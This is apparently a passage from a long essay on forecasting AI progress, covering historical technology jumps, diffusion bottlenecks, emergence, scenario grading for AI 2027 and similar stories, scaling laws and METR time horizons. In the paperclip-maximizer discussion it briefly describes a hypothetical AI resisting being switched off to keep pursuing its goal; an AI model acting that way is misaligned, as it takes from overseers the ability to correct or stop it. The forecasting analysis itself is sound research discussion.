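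Some of the waste remains, however, because a model that solves a hard problem for one user usually can't draw on that experience when it works for the next. If developers find a good way for AI systems to keep and share what they learn, progress could speed up for much the same reason as it did in humans.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Human evolution happened only once, but the history of technology offers many cases. Researchers at AI Impacts collected examples of possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, some made in response to a bounty. For each one, they chose a measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, to see how early each new record came. If a measure had been rising in a straight line by 2 units a year and the last record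 was 600, an invention that reached 800 five years later would represent 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years across 38 trends. Many were in trends so noisy or sparse that a jump meant little, so the researchers also judged which ones were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century:

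- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the steamship Great Eastern, in the size of ships
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, in the speed of short messages
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in the speed of crossing the ocean
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of bridge spans
- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War, in altitude
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power for a given weight
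- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a superconductor discovered in 1987, in the warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance

Some famous inventions aren't on the list. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling when penicillin arrived, and it caused no sudden drop.

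The causes of these jumps are more useful to an AI forecaster than their number. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) attributes the jump in transatlantic travel speed to a threshold in how far planes could fly. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane was about as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the ocean. But early planes couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Planes got faster as their range slowly increased, and by the time one crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as a ship, so years of steady progress appeared in the record as a single jump.

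Missiles followed the same pattern, but an unpowered missile also has to travel extremely fast to cross the Atlantic at all, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted this jump. Such forecasts require tracking a technology before it can compete on the measure that people care about.

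Several causes combined to make nuclear weapons a sudden jump in explosive power. They used a newly discovered physical process, they needed a minimum amount of material to work, and the United States spent a huge sum on them soon after scientists realized they were possible. Over roughly a thousand years, earlier explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

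Other jumps depended more on what people wanted. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly, as far as Grace could tell, because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. The Germans meant the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, so they accepted a small shell and poor accuracy in return for range. An AI company could produce a jump like this without a scientific breakthrough by spending far more than its rivals on one ability.

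Jumps were much more common in single features of products than in other measures. The 16 trends in features such as ship size had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A feature is a good quality of a product but not its whole purpose, and a product can improve suddenly in one feature while getting worse in others. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power. Similarly, a jump on one AI benchmark is only weak evidence of a jump in how useful AI is overall.

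After a jump, progress often continued at a different rate than before. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking. If it is correct, forecasters who see a jump in AI should also expect faster progress afterwards.

### What the base rate can bear

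About 32% of the trends had at least one robust jump of more than a century's progress. This figure is not a reliable estimate of the probability of a jump in AI, because the researchers had gone looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) said the sample was probably "heavily skewed" towards large ones, and regards the figure as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. For comparison, its author assumed that a stricter investigation would confirm about a third of these as large and robust. That would give 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

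Whether a forecaster counts years or data points matters even more. Trends in the AI Impacts study averaged 0.001 large robust jumps a year, which would make the chance of one in any decade about 1%. But 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. Suppose AI companies release ten record-setting models a year. That would add 100 data points over a decade, and the chance of at least one jump would be about 76%. That figure is surely too high, because a large jump is less likely between records set a few weeks apart than between records set decades apart, but 1% may be too low for a field that changes so quickly.

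The study included two AI trends, in image recognition and chess, and found no jump of ten years or more in either. But ten years is a very high bar for AI, and the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data. Overall, the study is good evidence that large jumps happen and that thresholds, new physical effects and unusual spending can cause them, but it gives almost no basis for assigning a specific probability to a jump in AI.

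### How slowly inventions spread

An invention can be far ahead of its trend and still take decades to matter to most people. Factory owners could buy electric dynamos from the 1870s, but American factories took nearly half a century to reorganise themselves to take full advantage of them, according to a study by the economist Paul David that DeLong describes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. Productivity lagged until factories had the new layouts, skills and business models they needed.

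In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to spread in a similar way. They divide progress into four stages: invention of new methods, innovation that turns those methods into products, adoption by users, and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model in the laboratory doesn't quickly change the economy. *Lab vs. Life* emphasises that the stages also feed back into each other. Inventors learn what to improve from how people use their products, which is one reason self-driving cars have taken about twenty years to develop. Slow adoption might therefore slow invention too.

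Narayanan and Kapoor count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, but that this would take decades, and they reject a fast takeoff.

Much of Narayanan's recent evidence concerns bottlenecks. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. His team also tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability, which includes producing consistent results and detecting their own failures, improved by only five or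 ten percentage points.

Those reliability results could also support the opposite forecast. A company can't leave even a very capable AI unsupervised if it fails unpredictably, just as nobody could cross the Atlantic in a fast plane without enough range. If reliability eventually passes the level that companies need, they might start using several years' worth of improvements at once. Low reliability would then have delayed AI's effects and made them more sudden.

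Three objections seem important. First, old rates of adoption may be out of date. An article published by the IMF (2025) notes that productivity gains from information technology were much faster and larger than the early gains from steam, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. Second, a capable AI could help a company rewrite its software, retrain its staff and reorganise its work, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign the factory around it. Third, AI companies can use their own systems as soon as they work, without waiting for customers to adopt them. Slow diffusion is therefore least likely to hold back AI research, the one activity that could speed up everything else.

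Narayanan has moved some way towards the third objection. In 2025 remarks published by O'Reilly, he said that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to be an exception to the usual slow pattern. In his July 2026 talk, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. New medicines, for instance, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

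In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation to study these bottlenecks, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. They also treat bottlenecks as something institutions can change. For example, if clinical trials are slow, they want to know whether institutions could speed them up without making them less safe.

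There is less disagreement about capability between these positions than the word "normal" implies. The history of electricity is evidence about how long a new ability takes to affect the economy. It is very weak evidence about when AI will become able to automate research, or whether that will happen suddenly. Someone could consistently expect both a jump in capability next year and slow economic change afterwards.

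### When more is different

Jacob Steinhardt took the title of *More Is Different for AI* from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour. Enough uranium packed closely together starts a nuclear chain reaction, which a small amount can't do. Nearly everyone in a small human population has to farm or hunt, but in a large, dense population some people can produce enough food for others to become potters, soldiers or scholars.

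Steinhardt calls both of these emergence, but only the uranium reaction starts at a sharp threshold, which he calls a phase transition. Specialization develops gradually as the population grows. Emergence therefore doesn't have to be sudden, and forecasters can't tell from either example which kind to expect from AI.

His argument about AI starts with past changes that came from having more of something, such as storage or computation. Researchers had proposed learning translation from statistics in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988, when storing large collections of text was becoming affordable. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Later, more computation made it possible to train deep neural networks that beat hand-designed methods. Then larger language models began to learn new tasks from a few examples, without being trained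 specifically to do so. Whether language models gain particular abilities abruptly depends partly on how researchers measure them. His fourth case was the discovery that small networks trained on arithmetic can fail on new problems for a long time and then suddenly start solving them.

Steinhardt dated these four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Since the gaps were getting shorter, he expected trends to break more often. If he is right, the history of past trends is itself a reason to expect that extrapolating current ones will keep failing.

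Four dates are weak evidence of a trend. Steinhardt acknowledged that selection bias and his easier recall of recent events had probably skewed his list. The cases also differ greatly in scale. Cheap storage changed a whole field over many years, while the arithmetic result describes what happens inside one small network during training. Someone counting changes that small could find many recent ones, because far more people now study neural networks closely.

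The argument supports one useful prediction, that larger systems will have some important abilities or faults that small ones gave little sign of. This is a good reason to test each new generation of models for things the previous one couldn't do. But the prediction doesn't specify which abilities will appear, at what scale, or how suddenly.

To predict a sudden change, a forecaster has to know the mechanism. Physicists can work out how much uranium a chain reaction needs because they know what happens to the neutrons. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which either escape or split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Larger, denser pieces lose a smaller share of their neutrons, so there is a critical size. No one has a comparable calculation for most abilities of AI systems, so comparing AI to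 uranium adds little to the observation that AI might change suddenly.

### How to test an analogy

An analogy with AI is informative when the same cause is at work in both cases, not merely when both are powerful, important or complex. The comparison with transatlantic flight meets this test, since we can look for AI abilities that are improving steadily but can't yet be used because they lack something else, such as reliability. The comparison with electricity is useful for work that requires companies to reorganise, but much less so for research inside AI companies. The comparison with human evolution depends on whether AI has hidden potential like the potential that culture released in humans.

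It also helps to have many independent cases, but these are hard to count. The rise of humans is a single case. AI Impacts' ten events probably amount to fewer than ten independent cases, since four came from closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, and the Great Eastern, which is also on the list, laid the second telegraph cable. Steinhardt prefers complex systems to humans as an anchor partly because there are many of them. But if some complex systems change sharply and others gradually, adding more examples won't show which kind AI will resemble.

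Finally, a forecaster should name a result that would count against the analogy. Christiano's version would be weakened if developers discovered a simple change that brought several years of progress at once in an ability they had already been trying to improve. Yudkowsky's would lose support if AI passed human ability in one field after another while its usefulness kept rising at the same rate as before. A surge in productivity across the whole economy within a few years of a new capability would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's. "More is different" is the hardest to refute, because almost any new ability would seem to confirm it. Steinhardt offered to bet that there would be more phase transitions, but a fair bet would have to define a phase transition and set a deadline in advance.

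## Thought experiments and imagined scenarios

Analogies only work if something similar has happened before. When there is no good precedent, forecasters can use thought experiments or scenarios. In a thought experiment, they fix one assumption about a future AI, such as that it pursues its goal perfectly, and work out what would follow. The result usually has no dates, so it can't turn out to be early or late. In a scenario, forecasters write a dated story of the coming years, which people can later check against events. They have now done this for three well-known scenarios.

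### What would a perfect optimizer do?

The most famous thought experiment in the field is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Someone asks an AI to make paperclips, and it turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. The story illustrates how an AI would behave if it were an ideal optimizer, meaning that it always found the best way to achieve its goal. For instance, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while off.

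In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) defended this kind of reasoning because its errors differ from those of the alternatives. Extrapolating from current systems misses emergent abilities, and comparing AI with people may exaggerate the similarity. Reasoning about an ideal optimizer often leads to conclusions that contradict both. These contradictions make many machine learning researchers sceptical of it, but they are also why Steinhardt wanted to use it alongside the other two approaches.

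He admitted that thought experiments tend to get the details wrong. The ideal optimizer thought experiment, for instance, leaves out that training usually changes neural networks smoothly and that the networks often apply what they've learned to new cases in natural ways. He thought this made people who relied on it too pessimistic.

Early thought experiments often featured a single AI far more powerful than any other, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. So far he has been right. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the lead among the top American companies at two months or less, and in August 2026 the group estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the frontier.

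Real AI systems are much more uneven than an ideal optimizer, which would be good at everything that served its goal. The AI agents of 2025 did some impressive work but still failed at simple tasks, and nobody would have predicted this by imagining an ideal optimizer. The thought experiment may yet describe AI at the limit of its development, but it has been a poor guide to the order in which abilities arrive.

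Steinhardt's own favourite thought experiment assumed that an agent does most of its learning while it works, not while developers train it. Training adjusts a network slowly, but a model can learn from what it reads almost immediately. Such an agent's abilities could therefore change suddenly, and its developers would have less influence over what it became. Agents can now work on one task for hours and use what they discover along the way, but they still usually lose those lessons afterwards, so the assumption has only partly come true and the predicted sudden change is untested. The thought experiment gives forecasters a reason to watch for agents that retain what they learn, but it doesn't provide a year or a probability.

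### Writing the future one year at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on imagined futures. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. When he wrote it, ChatGPT didn't exist and almost nobody outside the field had talked to a language model.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo tells the journalist Clara Collier that he made his predictions mostly by asking what the obvious next step would be. He expected that once models could predict text well, developers would train them to chat, and then to write notes to themselves before answering. After that, developers would have several models call on one another and check each other's work. Kokotajlo called these arrangements "bureaucracies" and expected them to matter more than model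 size by 2025. Developers now call the notes "chain of thought" and build many of their agents much as he described. He thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

He also predicted that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recover the cost of training their models, that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. The export controls came in 2022, two years before he expected them. He expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots regularly by 2026, which was slightly too cautious, as more than a billion people now use AI.

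His biggest miss was predicting that AI would make propaganda so effective that American liberals and conservatives would end up using largely separate internets. He also thought new factories would end the chip shortage by 2024, and that companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research instead. He expected assistants to play video games with their users too, but hadn't worked out how much it would cost to process the video or how little companies would earn from the feature.

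*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the story's first three years. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong, although its own total line is two short. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. We should expect such a decline when each year of a story depends on the one before. The grader's impression was that technical predictions did better than those about society, probably because the next technical step depends mostly on what is possible, while effects on society also depend on what companies, governments and voters choose to do.

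These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario. Some predictions were also vague. The grader marked as wrong a claim that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, but a reader thought it was exactly right. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone having noticed.

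### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is more an argument than a story, but it too follows a single timeline. He predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, computing clusters costing a trillion dollars, and a race between the United States and China. For *How did Leo do* (2026), Jamie Harris had the AI model Claude check the main claims against the evidence available in March 2026.

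Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts were about the inputs to AI. He expected growth in training compute and better algorithms to each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, together multiplying effective compute by about ten a year. Nathan Delisle, who audited the essay's numbers a year after it came out, found that the evidence roughly supported this pace. Investment in computing has grown faster than Aschenbrenner projected.

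His clearest error was about open models, which anyone can download. He expected them to fade as the leading companies kept their methods secret, but the best ones are only months behind the frontier. The very best models are still proprietary, as he predicted, but his case for guarding model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as state secrets depends on secrecy holding rivals back for longer than that.

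A forecast's grade depends on the choice of measure, and for something that grows as quickly as AI revenue, the error in time is more informative than the error in dollars. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in March 2026 the highest estimate was $60 billion. That was $40 billion short, but if revenue was still growing fourfold a year, it would have reached $100 billion in a little over four months, about a month late. On a lower estimate of $45 billion, the prediction would have been three or four months late.

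By one reader's count in mid-2026, three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track, one was wrong, and four were still open or too early to judge. Those four include Aschenbrenner's most important claims, that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2027 and that an intelligence explosion would follow.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2027* in April 2025, drawing on trend extrapolation, war games and expert comments. In the story, AI agents improve steadily through 2025 and 2026. During 2027 they take over coding and then research at OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, and by about the end of the year they produce superintelligence. Meanwhile, the US government builds closer ties with the AI companies, and China steals the leading model's weights.

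Scott Alexander, who helped with the text, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team thought there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it, and other members had later medians. If events run somewhat behind the scenario, that isn't evidence against what the team believed.

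They planned to write the story as a concrete path, wait, check whether events were following it, and estimate how fast they were moving compared with the story. If the pace was 50%, something that took six months in the story would take a year in reality, and they would stretch the rest of the story to match.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
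|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue, at a yearly rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon for coding at 80% success | Rising along a curve to full coding automation in 2027 | 1.04 times or 0.66 times that pace, depending on the curve |
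| Uplift in AI software research | Already substantial in early 2025 | Far behind |
| Computation | Growing quickly | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Time horizon has two grades because the graph the team originally published contained a mistake. Progress was slightly ahead of the curve their model implied but well behind the one they published.

Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, scored only 17% of the expected pace, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. By the end of 2025, AI was giving about as much help as they had assumed for the start. Uplift had since grown at roughly the expected rate, but from a lower starting point. Forecasters can't tell a late start from slow growth using a single figure for pace.

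The story's qualitative predictions mostly came true. Agents that could order food or book a trip appeared in 2025, but few people used them. Coding agents spread quickly, though not especially through workplace chat programs as they do in the story. The largest error was giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals.

### One set of results, several verdicts

The team's headline figure was that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the story. They combined the predictions within each category, then took the mean or median across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computation, where progress was close to schedule.

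The choice matters because the method uses the pace to set new dates. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts from about January 2027 to January 2028, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by each pace gives the following dates:

| How the predictions are combined | Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
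| By category, highest result | 66% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 results can therefore put superintelligence anywhere within an 18-month range. The team had good reason to average by category, because the number of chips a company buys is an input, and the main uncertainty is what AI will be able to do with them. At a 65% pace, they estimated that the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in computation and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

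*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier assessment by an outsider, was more favourable. It estimated that reality was only about a month behind the story in the autumn of 2025, because the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But a one-month delay over roughly the first four months means that events were moving at about 80% of the story's pace, and at that rate the delay would grow to five months by January 2027. The AI Futures Project judged the same period more strictly because it counted the missed SWE-bench score.

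In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may have come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that were among the worst misses. It also dropped some predictions about computation, which had mostly been on pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

The worst error in that round was in forecasting how prominent AI would be as a public issue. The team wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It also judged that the chapter "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, had not come true, while the previous chapter, on coding automation, had held up well.

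Then, in November, the assessment reversed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It relied on METR's estimates that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

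The November figure covers one quantity at one company, so it isn't directly comparable with the 65% and 75% averages. METR's plausible range for the overall speed was also wide, at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speedup due to AI is only about 1.2x and may not be ahead of schedule. Uplift was the worst category in February, yet a closely related measure was ahead of schedule nine months later. AI may really have sped up that much, or one or both of the estimates may be badly off.

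The reversal shows a weakness of rescaling, which assumes that the pace will stay constant. The story describes an acceleration, so a forecaster who extends the pace measured before the acceleration begins may get a date that is much too late. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's own model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

Good grades for 2025 and 2026 are also weak evidence about 2027. For about two years the story mostly continues existing trends, and someone who doubted that AI could ever automate research might have made similar predictions for that period. Their predictions would differ only once AI begins to speed up its own development. November's result is therefore more relevant to the story's main claim than all the earlier grades, but it is also the least certain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026)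 agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Detail makes a story less likely

Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a scenario has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all twenty is about 12%. Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that anyone who writes a complete story will get many things wrong, and said he sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts with probabilities.

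A scenario writer who always picks the most likely next step will tend to end the story too early, because a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Suppose a story has five independent steps, each with a 75% chance of taking six months and a 25% chance of taking two years. The writer gives each step six months, so the story lasts two and a half years. But the chance of finishing that soon is only about 24%, and the median is four years. A scenario can therefore follow the author's best guess at every step and still be much faster than the author's median forecast.

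Kokotajlo's main defence of scenarios is that writing out the details shows whether a possibility makes sense. The author sometimes finds that each step is reasonable, and sometimes finds holes in the plot that can't be fixed. The author can also come across questions that nobody has asked. Kokotajlo started thinking about how chatbots would come to describe themselves, and what people would make of it, only when his 2021 story reached that point. Two people who argue about a "fast takeoff" may also discover what they disagree about once each has written down what they expect.

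Details also make mistakes easier to find. Someone who predicted in 2021 that AI would be very important by 2026 was right but learned little from it. Kokotajlo wrote that new factories would end the chip shortage by 2024, so he could find out that he had overestimated how quickly companies build them. The conjunction objection is a decisive reason not to treat a scenario as a probability forecast, but a much weaker reason not to use one to measure progress. A scenario can be wrong about China and still help track how quickly AI is improving.

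Readers don't always distinguish between these uses. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a single claim it contains, which is impossible. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A date in the title probably makes the problem worse. Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 partly because Kokotajlo still considered that the single most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. But a reader who remembers only the title will remember 2027 as the forecast. Vivid detail can also make readers trust a scenario less. Collier thought parts of *AI 2027* felt like science fiction, and many readers asked why they should trust it. It's safer to take the order of events from a scenario and the probabilities from the authors' separate forecasts.

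### When authors grade themselves

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, chose the measures for grading it, decided how to combine them, and later decided which old predictions to drop. Each choice may have been reasonable, but together they could move the result from 58% to 84% in February alone. The team also had to estimate uplift, one of the most important quantities, because nobody can observe it directly. Its members' reputations depend partly on the scenario, and they want governments and companies to act on their forecasts.

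There are some reasons to trust them anyway. They published their estimates in a spreadsheet, chose the less flattering way of averaging in February, and graded themselves harshly on uplift. In August they acknowledged that subconscious bias towards their existing views might have affected the inputs they chose for their forecasting model. The same bias could affect the grades they choose.

Outside graders haven't solved the problem. The one who assessed Kokotajlo's 2021 story consulted Lifland, and Harris left most of the analysis to an AI model. Authors could help most by publishing the measures, their weights and the name of an independent grader with the scenario. For *AI 2027*, that would have settled in April 2025 whether computation should make up nearly half of the result or be only one of several categories.

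## Extrapolating measured trends

Many forecasters now start from measurements of AI itself. They record what the best systems could do at various dates, fit a curve to the results, and extend it into the future.

Extrapolating measured trends uses data on AI itself rather than on analogies such as brains and steam engines. It also needs fewer assumptions. Cotra's largest error in Bio Anchors was her figure for algorithmic progress. Extrapolating the performance of AI systems requires no such figure, because the trend already includes the effects of better algorithms and more computation. New models come out every few weeks, so forecasters soon find out when they are wrong. The main weakness is that a fitted curve leaves out the causes of progress. If whatever has been driving progress runs out or speeds up, the old data may not show this in advance.

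### Scaling laws

The most regular trend in AI relates the size of a training run to loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, so a model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

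Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as models get bigger and train on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known formula for this:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data.

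DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81, or a probability of about 16%. The part of the loss above 1.69 falls by half. If training computation grows fivefold a year, the hundredfold increase takes a little under three years.

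Developers can fit such a formula to small training runs and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. But loss is the wrong quantity for forecasting transformative AI, because nobody knows what loss a model would need to automate scientific research. The formula also covers only learning to predict text, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

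### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Test scores are closer to what forecasters care about, but a single test soon becomes too easy to distinguish the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score, using the method that Ho and colleagues applied to their 179 models. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The model's expected score is

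1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the scores at once lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. But on software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

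The index is useful for noticing changes in the rate of progress. METR used it to assess Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025. Progress was already fast in that period, since Ho and colleagues found that its rate had nearly doubled around April 2024. If their estimate and METR's are both right, Anthropic's models are improving almost four times as fast as the best models did before April 2024, but both estimates are very uncertain.

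The trend in a combined score is much less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear. Someone can extend the line to a score of 180 and read off the year, but 180 doesn't correspond to any kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as a tradeoff of combining so many tests. METR's time horizon uses similar statistics but expresses the result in hours of human work.

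### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. About four people usually try each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a single slow attempt has less influence than it would in an ordinary average. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

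An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

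*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons at 80% success were roughly one-fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.6. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% success would then succeed on 80% of attempts at 24-minute tasks, 65% at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks.

However, the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement of reliability. METR cautions that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom independently. If an AI improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the AI hasn't become worse at anything.

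A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure uses the time a task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the code well might need much less time.

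A model with a two-hour horizon can complete some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extending the line

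If time horizons grow exponentially, the forecast is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon now, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. The best measured horizon in November 2025 was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. With a doubling time of 7 months, twelve months of progress would raise it to about 16 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach about 50. After two years the forecasts would be 54 hours and 508 hours, nearly ten times apart.

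Rearranging the formula to t = d × log₂(H/H₀) gives a date instead. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or five doublings from 5 hours. AI would reach that horizon in October 2028 at the slower rate and in May 2027 at the faster one.

The doubling time is the most important number to get right, because an error in the starting level matters much less. If the true horizon in November 2025 was only half an hour, a tenth of the estimate, every later date in the forecast would arrive 3.3 doublings later, which is two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

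### Which part of the past to extend

In March 2025, METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, based on models released since 2019. That estimate soon appeared to be too long. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 by then.

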